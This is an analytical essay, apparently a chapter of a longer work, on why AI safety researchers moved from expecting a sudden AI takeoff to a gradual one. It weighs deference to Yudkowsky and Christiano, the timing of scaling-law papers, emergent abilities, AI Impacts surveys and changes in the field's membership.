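Many people trusted Yudkowsky in particular. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* says they did so because he had probably thought about the subject more than anyone else and had developed many of the first arguments. But the post also says that he made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at each stage of his career, and had not obviously learned from them. It concludes that his estimates of AI risk deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers. Another sceptic described their own doubts about AI risk as largely a reaction to a worldview that had circulated around MIRI, LessWrong and some associated training programmes between 2016 and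 2019. They admitted that they had understood that worldview imperfectly.

Supporters of the older view could answer that people who knew the arguments best tended to accept them. The economist Philip Trammell questioned this kind of appeal in an essay discussed on LessWrong about five years after *Superintelligence* appeared. He was writing about the claim that AI poses a serious existential risk. He thought most people who had really engaged with the arguments accepted that claim, with Hanson perhaps the only exception by a strict standard of engagement. But that could happen even if the claim were false, because people who find the first arguments unconvincing usually stop reading.

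Suppose 1,000 people hear an argument for a claim, and half find it unconvincing and leave. The rest hear a second argument and then a third, with half leaving each time. The 125 who remain found all three arguments convincing, so a poll of only these people would show complete agreement, whether or not the claim was true. Trammell noted that in other movements, too, the people who know the arguments for the cause best are usually its members.

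One reader doubted that the process would work this way for a false claim, because people who went deep enough would eventually reach the bad arguments and the counterarguments, and might end up with more accurate beliefs than those who had left early. The objection is fair if the counterarguments are easy to find. But in Garfinkel's account, there were too few in the years after *Superintelligence*, so a person could have read a great deal without finding a detailed case for continuous progress.

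Another participant disputed that nearly all knowledgeable people agreed. This person had engaged with the main arguments but remained sceptical, and did not think this was unusual among people working on the problem. Most staff at the Future of Humanity Institute had apparently been fairly optimistic even when *Superintelligence* came out. According to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, four of the optimists AI Impacts interviewed, including the newsletter's author, were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments and thought discontinuities relatively unlikely. Evidently, people could know the arguments for fast takeoff well and still reject them.

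Trammell's process may also help explain the shift. One reader thought that prominent writers on AI risk had relied too much on a single argument, such as an intelligence explosion. Someone who heard only that argument and found it weak would have had little reason to stay in the field. After Christiano described a catastrophe that did not need a sudden leap, that person could reject the leap and still want to work on AI safety. The share of well-informed people who expected a slow takeoff would then rise without anyone copying anyone else.

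Even if the older view was a fashion, the newer one could be too, since people who had deferred to Yudkowsky could have begun deferring to Christiano. Imagine a field of 100 people in which 20 assess the arguments and the other 80 adopt whichever view most of those 20 hold. At first 8 of the 20 expect a slow takeoff, so the 80 expect a fast one, and only 8 per cent of the field expects a slow one. Then six of the 20 read a good essay and change their minds. Now 14 of the 20 expect a slow takeoff, the 80 follow them, and the share of the field expecting one rises to 94 per cent. Of the 86 people who switched, 80 were deferring both before and after, but they switched only because an argument had convinced the other six.

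## Whether belief came before the scaling evidence

Deep-learning systems, which learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, improve in a remarkably regular way as their makers spend more on them. This regularity looks like excellent evidence for gradual progress, but the best-known measurements of it came after people in AI safety had begun to expect a slow takeoff. Researchers at OpenAI published them in January 2020, almost two years after Christiano's essay and about two and a half years after Max Daniel heard insiders say that something had replaced the older model. Either people in the field knew about the regularity before it was public, or something else convinced them.

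### What a scaling law measures

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied systems that learn to predict the next token of a text, a token being a word or part of a word. They trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. For each one they measured the loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. If a model has enough data and trains for long enough, its loss *L* depends on its number of parameters *N* roughly as follows:

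*L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of about 2.30, equivalent to giving the right token a 10 per cent chance every time. Doubling the model to 3 billion parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, which lowers it to 2.18, equivalent to a chance of about 11 per cent. Each further doubling cuts the remaining loss by another 5 per cent, so halving the loss takes a model about 9,000 times as large. The exponent for compute is smaller, at 0.050, so halving the loss by adding compute takes about a million times as much.

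The curve shows no threshold at which models suddenly begin to predict much better. Design details also mattered little. Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, and the loss hardly changed. This counts against the old idea that a small team could find one clever design and overtake everyone with a bigger budget. It doesn't rule that idea out, because the researchers could test only existing designs.

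"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" predicted that its scaling laws would eventually fail. Its formulas for data and compute contradict each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though the paper says either figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. A scaling law summarizes past measurements, and nobody has a satisfying explanation of why it holds.

### The order of events

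The most famous AI results of 2016 and 2017 were in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016. In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself and passed human level within three days.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence for his side of the argument with Hanson. Hanson's view, as he understood it, was that an AI would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge about each subject, which would prevent sudden gains. AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human knowledge of Go and played better without it. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human, without redesigning themselves. Yudkowsky admitted this was faster than he would have predicted.

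In Overcoming Bias' *How Different AGI Software*, Hanson replied to Yudkowsky's claims about Go. He agreed that a small, secretive team can sometimes make one large advance, but thought this was rare. After AlphaGo Zero he added that one capable system built around one simple tool is little evidence of how complex a broadly capable system must be. That is a fair point about Go, but anyone following the headlines in those years had at least as much reason to move towards Yudkowsky's view as away from it. If opinion was moving away from his view, as Daniel remembered, Go was probably not the cause.

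Better evidence for gradual progress appeared in December 2017, with much less publicity. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese company Baidu trained systems for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on portions of a data set, each about twice the size of the last. In all four fields, error fell along a power law, the same kind of curve that Kaplan and colleagues later found. The exponents ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. For translation it was about 0.13, so doubling the data cut the error by roughly 8 per cent. Better model designs lowered the error but did not seem to change the exponent.

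Hestness and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, from 2001, in which a language system seems to have improved along a power law as its training text grew to a billion words. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) lists several more reports from 2015 onwards. Anyone in AI safety could have found this evidence before Christiano published his essay in February 2018. But the parts of the essay that readers argued about, on precursors, chimpanzees and the history of technology, did not depend on that evidence.

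Accounts of scaling usually also include OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, which reported in May 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, or more than tenfold a year. But by Kaplan and colleagues' formula, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only 11 per cent. The smooth curve therefore depended on compute growing much too fast to continue for long.

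GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links it to Kaplan and colleagues' advice to spend extra compute mostly on larger models. For every tenfold increase in compute, they had recommended a model about five times as large and only twice as much training data.

In March 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found that this advice was wrong and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The paper's 70-billion-parameter model, trained on about four times as much data, beat a 280-billion-parameter model that had used the same amount of compute. A busy and well-funded industry had missed this for two years, which somewhat supports Yudkowsky's view that such industries overlook good ideas. But the improvement was far smaller than the leaps he had in mind.

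| Date | Published evidence | Beliefs about takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | – | Hanson argues that AI will advance through many small insights |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | By mid-year, Daniel finds both MIRI's and Christiano's positions in circulation |
| Summer 2017 | – | Daniel hears that something has replaced the older model |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | Yudkowsky sees support for rapid gains |
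| December 2017 | Hestness and colleagues find power laws in four fields | – |
| February 2018 | – | Christiano publishes his case for slow takeoff |
| May 2018 | *AI and Compute* | – |
| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues publish laws for language models | – |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Garfinkel, later that year, says belief in sudden progress has fallen |
| March 2022 | The Chinchilla paper | – |

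The famous scaling results came too late to start the shift. They could have strengthened a belief people already held, or persuaded those who first considered the question after 2020. If Garfinkel is right that average views were still changing between 2017 and 2020, the early scaling papers may have contributed a little, though neither he nor Daniel mentioned them.

### What insiders knew

Some people knew about scaling well before 2020. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, guided Kaplan and colleagues' project while he was at OpenAI. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that he had formed his view gradually between 2014 and 2017. He first saw the pattern in speech recognition at Baidu, when he tried adding layers to a network, training it for longer and giving it more data. At first he assumed it was peculiar to speech, but he later saw it in robotics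 and in the video game Dota. He also didn't realise at first that other researchers weren't thinking along the same lines.

His dates are hard to pin down. In a second interview, with Patel in early 2026 (*Dario Amodei*), he said he had held the same hypothesis since 2017, when he wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it he argued that clever techniques matter much less than compute, data, training time and a few other ingredients. But he also said that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, and Contrary Research dates GPT-1 to June 2018. He may have been thinking of the work on GPT-1, which he remembered as happening in 2017. Later in the interview he said that when he "first saw the scaling back in 2019", he gave it about a 50 per cent chance of leading to what he expected. Perhaps he had noticed the pattern years before he trusted it to go that far.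 People also tend to remember having seen a success coming, and the head of an AI company has an obvious reason to remember it that way.

Christiano could have heard about this work at OpenAI. According to Filan (2021), he joined after finishing his doctorate in 2017 and eventually ran the language-model alignment team. Kaplan and colleagues thank him and Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, for discussions and comments on drafts, so at least two influential people in AI safety saw the results before the public did. The acknowledgement doesn't show what either of them knew in 2017, or that seeing the results early affected their views on takeoff.

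Daniel heard rumours of short timelines from OpenAI. If those timelines were based on OpenAI's experiments, insiders may have taken scaling to mean that powerful AI would come soon, not that it would come gradually.

### From smooth loss to slow takeoff

Inferring a slow takeoff from a scaling law requires assuming that abilities improve as smoothly as the loss does, and that their effects on the world are gradual. Kaplan and colleagues did not claim even the first, and warned that steady improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They noted that an economy's growth also looks smooth and gives no indication of which technologies are behind it.

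In the 2023 interview, Amodei said researchers could sometimes predict the loss to several significant figures, but found it very hard to predict when a model would learn arithmetic or programming. Such abilities sometimes appeared abruptly. He compared the problem to weather, where averages are much easier to forecast than a particular day.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) drew wide attention to these jumps. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

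A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and is marked correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time will answer correctly about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent accuracy per token it will succeed 11 per cent of the time, at 90 per cent 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent 90 per cent of the time. The test score can therefore stay near zero and then rise sharply while accuracy per token improves steadily. Amodei had seen something similar when models learned to add. The probability a model gave to the right answer would climb from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model started getting the sum right.

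In 2024, Du and colleagues reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even when scored with smoother metrics. So neither side was fully right, because some jumps disappear under a better measure and others remain.

For takeoff, the smoother measure isn't always the more useful one. A program with one wrong token in ten may not run at all, and its user cares about the whole answer. A reader of Astral Codex Ten made a similar complaint about Go, accepting that a graph of playing strength inside DeepMind between 2014 and 2018 would have looked continuous, but saying that progress looked discontinuous to everyone outside the team. People who can choose the measure, group and period afterwards can nearly always find a straight line. Christiano's view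 needs a measure that people could have chosen beforehand and that tracks what matters. The loss meets the first requirement much better than the second.

Even if AI abilities improve smoothly, their economic effects may be fast. In 2026, Amodei described two fast exponentials, one in what AI models can do and the other in how quickly businesses adopt them. He said that Anthropic's annual revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. If total AI output kept growing at that rate until it overtook human output, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test. Amodei did not expect the rate to last, and he thought that legal checks, security permissions and old software would delay adoption. These obstacles would slow the economic effects, but they need not slow an AI company that uses its own systems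 for research.

The strategic effects are even less closely tied to the loss. Yudkowsky's nuclear pile goes critical while its builders raise *k* smoothly, and an AI's loss could fall smoothly while it passes the point where it can escape control. Smooth loss was only slightly more likely on Christiano's view than on Yudkowsky's. Suppose someone who expected a slow takeoff would have given smooth loss a 90 per cent chance, and someone who expected a fast one 60 per cent. A reader evenly divided between the two views should then move to 60 per cent for slow takeoff. These figures are guesses, but a result that both sides could easily have accepted in advance can't justify a large change of mind.

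### The same evidence as a reason to expect fast takeoff

Some people took the progress of language models as evidence against slow takeoff. Kokotajlo pointed out that GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 had come out roughly a year apart, and that each was much better than the last. He thought that if AI progressed this way as it entered the human range, it would pass through that range quickly.

He also argued that someone who has separate reasons to expect very powerful AI within a few years, and who sees no economic transformation under way, should doubt that takeoff will be slow. Kokotajlo thought Christiano reasoned in the opposite direction, concluding that very powerful AI must be a long way off because takeoff would be slow and had not started. Both inferences are valid, and which one a person should make depends on whether they are more confident about timelines or about takeoff.

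Kokotajlo had another objection to Christiano's picture of an industry that keeps investing in whatever looks profitable. He argued that if AI was going to change the world within ten years, investors in 2020 had failed to notice. In that case, companies could probably build AI that powerful just by enlarging existing systems, and takeoff would be fairly fast once they decided to do so.

Yudkowsky also thought deep learning had turned out even further from Hanson's expectations than he himself had argued in 2008. He was unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity a system needed to start generalising and how fast such systems improved with more compute. But he also concluded, partly in the other side's favour, that if scaling alone could carry AI to human level or somewhat beyond, AI might stay for a while at levels that were interesting but not superintelligent. He had previously expected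 AI to get that far through self-improvement, which would be much harder to stop.

People also disagreed about how wide the range of human ability is. Amodei mentioned old diagrams of intelligence that put the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side. If they are that close, an AI that reaches the first will overtake the second almost at once. In 2023 he said the human range had turned out to be wide. Models could do some difficult kinds of writing while still making silly mistakes in fairly simple mathematical proofs, and they reached human level at different times in different tasks. He had not expected this ten years earlier. A wide range is evidence for slow takeoff because it means partly capable systems exist and people can use them.

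By 2026, though, Amodei was describing models that had gone from the level of a clever school pupil to the beginnings of doctoral and professional work in about three years. Fast enough progress can cover even a wide range of ability in a short time. Smooth scaling could therefore make someone both more confident that progress would be continuous and more worried that it would be quick.

### Old arguments and a new audience

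If published measurements did not start the shift, arguments might have. But that leaves Garfinkel's puzzle of why the arguments took hold only then, when people could have made them a decade earlier and sometimes did.

The record largely supports him. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the 2018 essay as revisiting some of Hanson's arguments and adding new ones. Hanson's case for many small insights dates from his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. Christiano's answer about chimpanzees was a more substantial addition, but it relied on how natural selection works, which biologists had understood for decades.

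One explanation is that people neglected the arguments until someone with more prestige made them. Hanson was an economist who doubted much of the case for worrying about AI. Christiano worked at a leading AI laboratory and had been writing about how to align systems like the ones it built. If this explanation is right, people who had read Hanson without being convinced should have changed their minds when Christiano said much the same thing.

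Christiano did not say quite the same thing as Hanson. Both were gradualists, but Hanson was much more relaxed about AI risk, while Christiano described a catastrophe for safety researchers to prevent. This difference in content may have made Christiano's view more welcome. Nor had people exactly neglected Hanson, since MIRI itself had published his side of the debate. Prestige may explain why some of them took gradualism more seriously in 2018, but the two men's arguments differ too much for a clean comparison.

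The other explanation is that deep learning made old arguments more credible. In 2008, people could easily imagine one programmer with a brilliant idea writing an AI that soon outclassed all others. That became harder to believe once good results depended on huge data sets and expensive hardware. Hanson had not changed his argument, but his premise that progress needs large resources and many contributions now seemed more plausible.

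Deep learning also weakened his claim that AI would need a great many specialised parts from different suppliers. AlphaGo Zero needed no store of human knowledge about Go, and language models later learned many subjects from one general method. Deep learning made a breakthrough by a lone programmer less plausible, but it made rapid gains across many subjects more plausible. People who took it as support for gradualism in general overlooked the second effect.

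Garfinkel noticed that the timing also fits the deep learning explanation poorly. If deep learning made the difference, the older view should have started losing ground by 2014, when deep learning was already succeeding and *Superintelligence* was winning new readers. But a delay of two or three years is plausible if safety researchers had to learn the subject first. Even Amodei, who was running the experiments himself, took about three years to decide that what he had seen in speech recognition applied generally.

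Deep learning seems the better explanation of why gradualism found an audience around 2016 or 2017, because it had changed what people imagined when they thought about AI. It is a much weaker explanation of why they then accepted a forecast about economic growth, which neither Go programs nor speech recognition could support. Christiano's standing may have mattered more in persuading them of that forecast.

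Garfinkel thought the field had reasoned badly whichever view was correct, because it had been either too slow to accept good arguments for continuity or too quick to accept bad ones. He may have been a little too severe, since the same argument can be weak in 2008 and strong in 2017 if one of its premises has gained support in the meantime. That excuses some of the delay in accepting Hanson's point about resources, but not the delay in accepting the point about chimpanzees, because nobody had learned anything new about them that mattered to the argument.

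## Whether machine-learning training changed minds or the membership changed

Deep learning also changed the daily work of AI safety researchers. In the mid-2010s MIRI put almost all its research effort into theory about how a highly reliable AI should reason and make decisions. By 2020 many of the field's researchers were training neural networks. If doing that work leads people to expect gradual progress, it could have changed opinion without any decisive argument. But the people who took it up may already have expected gradual progress, in which case their arrival would have shifted the field's average view even if nobody changed their mind.

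### What the work teaches

People who train neural networks see progress in small steps. While a model trains, they watch a graph of its error, which usually falls quickly at first and then more slowly for days or weeks. Then they change one thing, such as the size of a layer or the way they filter the data, and train again. A successful change usually makes a small improvement in the score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems. If each change removes 5 per cent of the remaining errors, a system that starts with 20 errors in 100 has about 12 after ten changes and fewer than 10 after fourteen, and no single change accounts for most of the improvement.

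The older view was that powerful AI depended on a few missing insights. If it needed five and did nothing useful until it had them all, researchers who had found four would still have nothing to show, and the fifth would make AI powerful almost at once. People who spend their time on deep theory may find this easier to imagine. Those who favoured MIRI's programme pointed to basic science such as the work of Maxwell, Einstein and Turing, although they were hoping for insights that would make AI safe rather than powerful.

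Most AI researchers work on something narrower than general AI. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) described general AI as a long-term guiding idea for a field that concentrates on specific scientific and engineering problems. Someone who has spent years on one of those problems will tend to see the next advance as another improvement to an existing system.

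There is some evidence that machine-learning researchers do see progress this way. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked them to imagine that the past decade had supplied only half as much of each of five inputs. On average, the researchers thought all five mattered substantially. They thought a slower fall in the cost of computing would have held AI back most, and less researcher effort or less progress in algorithms would have held it back least. These answers fit the view that progress comes from many contributions better than the view that it comes from rare insights, though so many people answered 0 or 100 per cent that some had probably misread the question.

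A small online poll suggests that people can train neural networks for a living and still think an important insight is missing. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, reports the October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers. About 52 per cent thought that artificial general intelligence still required a fundamental discovery, and only 19 per cent thought current methods were enough.

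The daily experience of smooth progress can also mislead researchers. They choose tests on which their systems can improve, because they can't compare systems using a test that every system fails, and they drop a test once every system passes it. So they mostly see abilities that are partway through their rise. They have also seen progress made by human researchers, which is limited evidence about progress made by AI systems doing the research. One forum commenter worried that Christiano's approach to alignment fit so well within ordinary machine learning that it might fail for reasons everybody would overlook. Forecasts that fit ordinary machine learning equally well could fail for the same kind of reason.

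Most practitioners in a 2016 survey also thought progress had sped up. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers were asked whether machine learning had advanced faster in the first or the second half of their careers. About two-thirds said the second half and about a tenth said the first. The median career was only six years long, so the acceleration they described had typically happened within a few years.

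### What machine-learning researchers said about an intelligence explosion

The 2016 survey was the first of four that AI Impacts has run among researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. It included a direct question about an intelligence explosion, which later surveys repeated. Respondents read an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" within less than five years. They then estimated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct.

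AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that 29 per cent of respondents thought the argument more likely right than wrong, the same share as in 2016. The share choosing "quite likely" fell from 12 to 9 per cent, while the share choosing "likely" rose from 17 to 20 per cent. "About even" rose from 21 to 24 per cent, "unlikely" stayed at 24 per cent and "quite unlikely" fell from 26 to 23 per cent.

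The surveys included two other questions about what would follow high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think the explosion argument at least about as likely right as wrong | 50% | 54% | 53% |
| Median chance that global technological progress speeds up dramatically within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
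| The same, within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Median chance that AI is vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Year in which high-level machine intelligence becomes as likely as not | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

In each survey year, between 200 and 400 people answered each question about an explosion, so differences of three or four points in the top row could easily be due to chance.

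If training in machine learning led people to reject an intelligence explosion, far fewer than half of these researchers should have found the argument plausible. But someone can accept the argument without expecting a fast takeoff. In the argument, the feedback loop only "could" have this effect, and it begins once AI already does nearly all research. Christiano could accept it, since he expected weaker systems to transform the economy before that point and growth to become very fast afterwards.

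The question about AI becoming vastly better than humans is more relevant to the dispute, and the researchers answered it much as gradualists would. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would reach that level within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and the middle half of answers ran from 1 to 25 per cent. The median chance for within thirty years was 50 per cent. Many of these researchers therefore expected a takeoff lasting decades, which is slower than either Hanson or Christiano had in mind.

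Their forecasts for particular jobs imply something similar. Grace and colleagues grouped the 2016 answers by the region where respondents had taken their first degree. Across Asia, Europe and North America, the median forecasts for when machines could replace workers ranged from 10 to 13 years for truck drivers, 31 to 46 years for surgeons, and 80 to 124 years for AI researchers. If those forecasts were right, AI could do much of the economy's work for decades before it took over its own development, which is roughly what Christiano meant by a slow takeoff. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and more of them named computing and mathematical jobs than any other kind. Researchers may have chosen work like their own because they know its difficulties best, or because they overrate them.

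In 2016, before most of the shift in AI safety, many machine-learning researchers already expected a slow takeoff, and any who were recruited into AI safety could have brought that expectation with them. This supports the idea that the average view shifted because the membership changed. The support is weaker if the recruits were not typical, and people who leave ordinary machine learning to work on catastrophic risk have presumably thought about that risk more than their colleagues. In the 2016 survey, a third of respondents said they had thought little or very little about when machines would match humans at everything.

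The stability of the answers is harder to interpret. Between 2016 and 2022 these researchers saw the scaling laws and GPT-3, yet their median answers about an intelligence explosion hardly moved. If such results were strong evidence for gradual progress, one might expect the people closest to them to have become more gradualist. Perhaps they already were gradualists, and AI safety was catching up with them. Their timelines can evidently move a long way while their expectations about takeoff stay the same. Their forecast for high-level machine intelligence came forward by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4. By the fourth survey it had come forward another five years, to 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

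Small changes in the questions also produce large changes in the answers. In 2016 respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outdo people at every task within 45 years, but when asked about every occupation, they gave the same chance within 122 years. In 2023 respondents who named the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50 per cent chance of arriving put it about 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. AI Impacts worded its question about an intelligence explosion the same way each time, so comparisons between years are more reliable than any single figure.

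People also worry about who answers these surveys. In 2016, 21 per cent of the researchers contacted replied, and Grace and colleagues found only small differences between them and a random sample of those who hadn't. The response rate fell to 15 per cent in 2023. Portfolio gives a rate of 10 per cent, from 19,874 invitations, for the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The organisers think this survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences the sample came from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*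 that the 2023 survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

The 2016 survey also offers a small test of whether doing machine learning gradually teaches people what to expect. If it does, those who have done it for longer should answer differently. Neither seniority nor number of citations predicted when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence, but the region where they took their first degree did. Respondents from Asia expected it in about 30 years and those from North America in about 74, although all of them had published at the same two conferences. These answers were about timelines, and the results for takeoff might have been different. Still, they suggest that researchers' expectations depend a great deal on influences other than machine-learning practice.

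### Practitioners who expected rapid change

Interviews from 2025 show that people with machine-learning training can hold quite different views about takeoff. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, including seven at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine at universities. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI systems would first speed up programming, then take over parts of research projects, and finally run whole projects. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as though it would follow naturally, though they disagreed about when it would happen and how fast it would be.

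People at the companies mostly thought incremental improvements would be enough to automate AI research. The academics more often saw fundamental obstacles that would require new concepts. One doctoral student, for example, doubted that language models could produce an idea that changes a whole field. So the people who most trusted incremental progress were also the most willing to take an intelligence explosion seriously. The belief that a key insight was missing had become a reason to doubt an explosion, whereas in 2008 it had been part of the case for a sudden leap.

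Different expectations about when AI will be able to do AI research can explain this reversal. Someone who expects small improvements and thinks AI research will be automated last can expect decades of economic change before any explosion. If programming and AI research are automated early, the same small improvements lead to the feedback loop before most other jobs have changed much. The 2016 respondents expected AI research to be automated near the end, while the 2025 interviewees mostly expected it soon after programming. The two groups could therefore reach different conclusions about takeoff even if both expected steady progress.

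One company researcher held the gradual view throughout. This person rejected the idea that self-improvement is absent today and will begin when somebody suddenly gets it working, and described the process as "much more gradual".

The interviews cannot show how common any of these views is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 accepted. They looked for people who had written about self-improving AI or whom earlier interviewees recommended, so those interested in the subject were more likely to be included. Some participants also thought that strong believers tend to move from universities to the companies. If so, the difference between the two groups is partly due to who moved rather than to what they learned from the work.

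More eminent practitioners have also taken the possibility seriously. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern deep learning, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). The question in the title does not commit any of them to expecting an explosion, but years of training neural networks evidently had not persuaded them that the idea was absurd.

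### Which came first, the training or the view

In 2020, Max Daniel credited the shift mainly to younger people with machine-learning backgrounds, who he thought tended to agree with Christiano more than with MIRI. He named Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Ben Garfinkel as a few who had become prominent. He said the change was arguably "a largely sociological phenomenon", because the successes of machine learning had led many more people to train in it.

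Shah replied that none of the three had a background in machine learning. He had been doing a doctorate on programming languages before he joined CHAI, Gleave had worked on distributed systems, and Garfinkel was in international relations. Shah added that Christiano's doctorate was in theoretical computer science. He suspected that they had all chosen machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach and thought they could achieve more that way. He made this point because he did not believe an explanation he sometimes heard for the disagreements between MIRI and the other groups, that people who like mathematics join MIRI and people who like machine learning join CHAI, OpenAI or DeepMind.

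Daniel accepted most of this. He said it was clearly false to suggest that Shah, Gleave and Christiano preferred machine learning for mainly social reasons, and he corrected his original comment. He still had the impression that more people with machine-learning backgrounds were arriving, but thought he had overstated the effect. He also noticed that he was a counterexample, because his background was in pure mathematics, yet he had long been sceptical of MIRI's theoretical research and more hopeful about Christiano's.

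Shah's reply reverses the supposed order of events. If people take up machine learning because they already disagree with MIRI, those who train networks will appear more gradualist in a survey even if their machine-learning training had no effect on their views. Three or four prominent cases are too few to show that this was the usual order. But these people influenced others, so how they arrived at their views matters more than their number suggests.

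Shah's reply is limited, though, because he knew his own reasons but was guessing about the others'. The disagreement he described was also about which research to do, and a person can prefer machine learning to MIRI's theory without expecting a slow takeoff. In practice the two views were connected. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* reports that he has more faith than MIRI that AI researchers will fix problems as they come up, and less faith in proving that AI systems are safe. His approach works much better if the problems appear in weaker systems first, and experiments on today's networks are more useful if tomorrow's will resemble them.

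A small initial leaning could still have grown with practice. Someone who chose machine learning because they were 60 per cent confident in gradual progress might have been 80 per cent confident after three years of watching training curves. Shah's account is consistent with this. In a later forum argument, one participant predicted that a typical MIRI researcher would find almost any experimental result less informative about alignment than the participant would. When people disagree so consistently about what experiments show, their views may diverge further as results accumulate.

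Training in machine learning does not always lead people to a view on AI safety. One person who had studied algorithms and machine learning for a master's degree later wrote a series of posts about failing to form one.

Garfinkel also thought that many people with less gloomy views had joined in the previous few years and had an influence, but he said this wasn't a very fundamental explanation. That seems right, because if newcomers moved the average, one still has to explain why they arrived with those views.

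### How much a change of membership can do

In the earlier example, 30 of an imaginary field's 40 members expected a fast takeoff, and 60 people joined, a fifth of whom expected one. If 260 people join instead, and a fifth of them expect a fast takeoff, the share of the field expecting one falls from 75 to 27 per cent without anyone changing their mind. A change in who belongs to the field (composition) can therefore produce nearly the same result as many changes of mind (conversion).

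| What happens | Expect a fast takeoff | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 40 | 75% |
| 260 people join and nobody changes their mind | 82 | 300 | 27% |
| 260 join and half of the original 30 change their minds | 67 | 300 | 22% |
| 260 join and ten of the original 30 leave | 72 | 290 | 25% |
| Nobody joins and 19 of the original 30 change their minds | 11 | 40 | 28% |

The share is about the same whether none of the original 30 change their minds or 19 do. If 260 people are joining anyway, the share falls by only five more percentage points when half the original believers change their minds. The average view of a fast-growing field is therefore very weak evidence of whether its older members were persuaded.

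Growth can shift a group's average opinion quickly, even if no member changes their mind. Going from 40 members to 300 in seven years means growing by about a third each year. At that rate, even if nobody leaves, nearly 60 per cent of members have been there for less than three years. Garfinkel thought average opinion had shifted over about three years, which is long enough for newcomers to account for most of a change.

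Even if opinion shifted because the membership changed, argument may have persuaded the new members before they joined. A student might have read *Superintelligence* in 2015 and found it convincing, changed her mind after reading Christiano in 2018, and taken a job in AI safety in 2019. She would appear in a count of members as a newcomer who expected a slow takeoff, and so as part of the change in membership, even though an essay had persuaded her. The count would be the same if she had never thought about takeoff until she arrived and then adopted her new colleagues' opinion.

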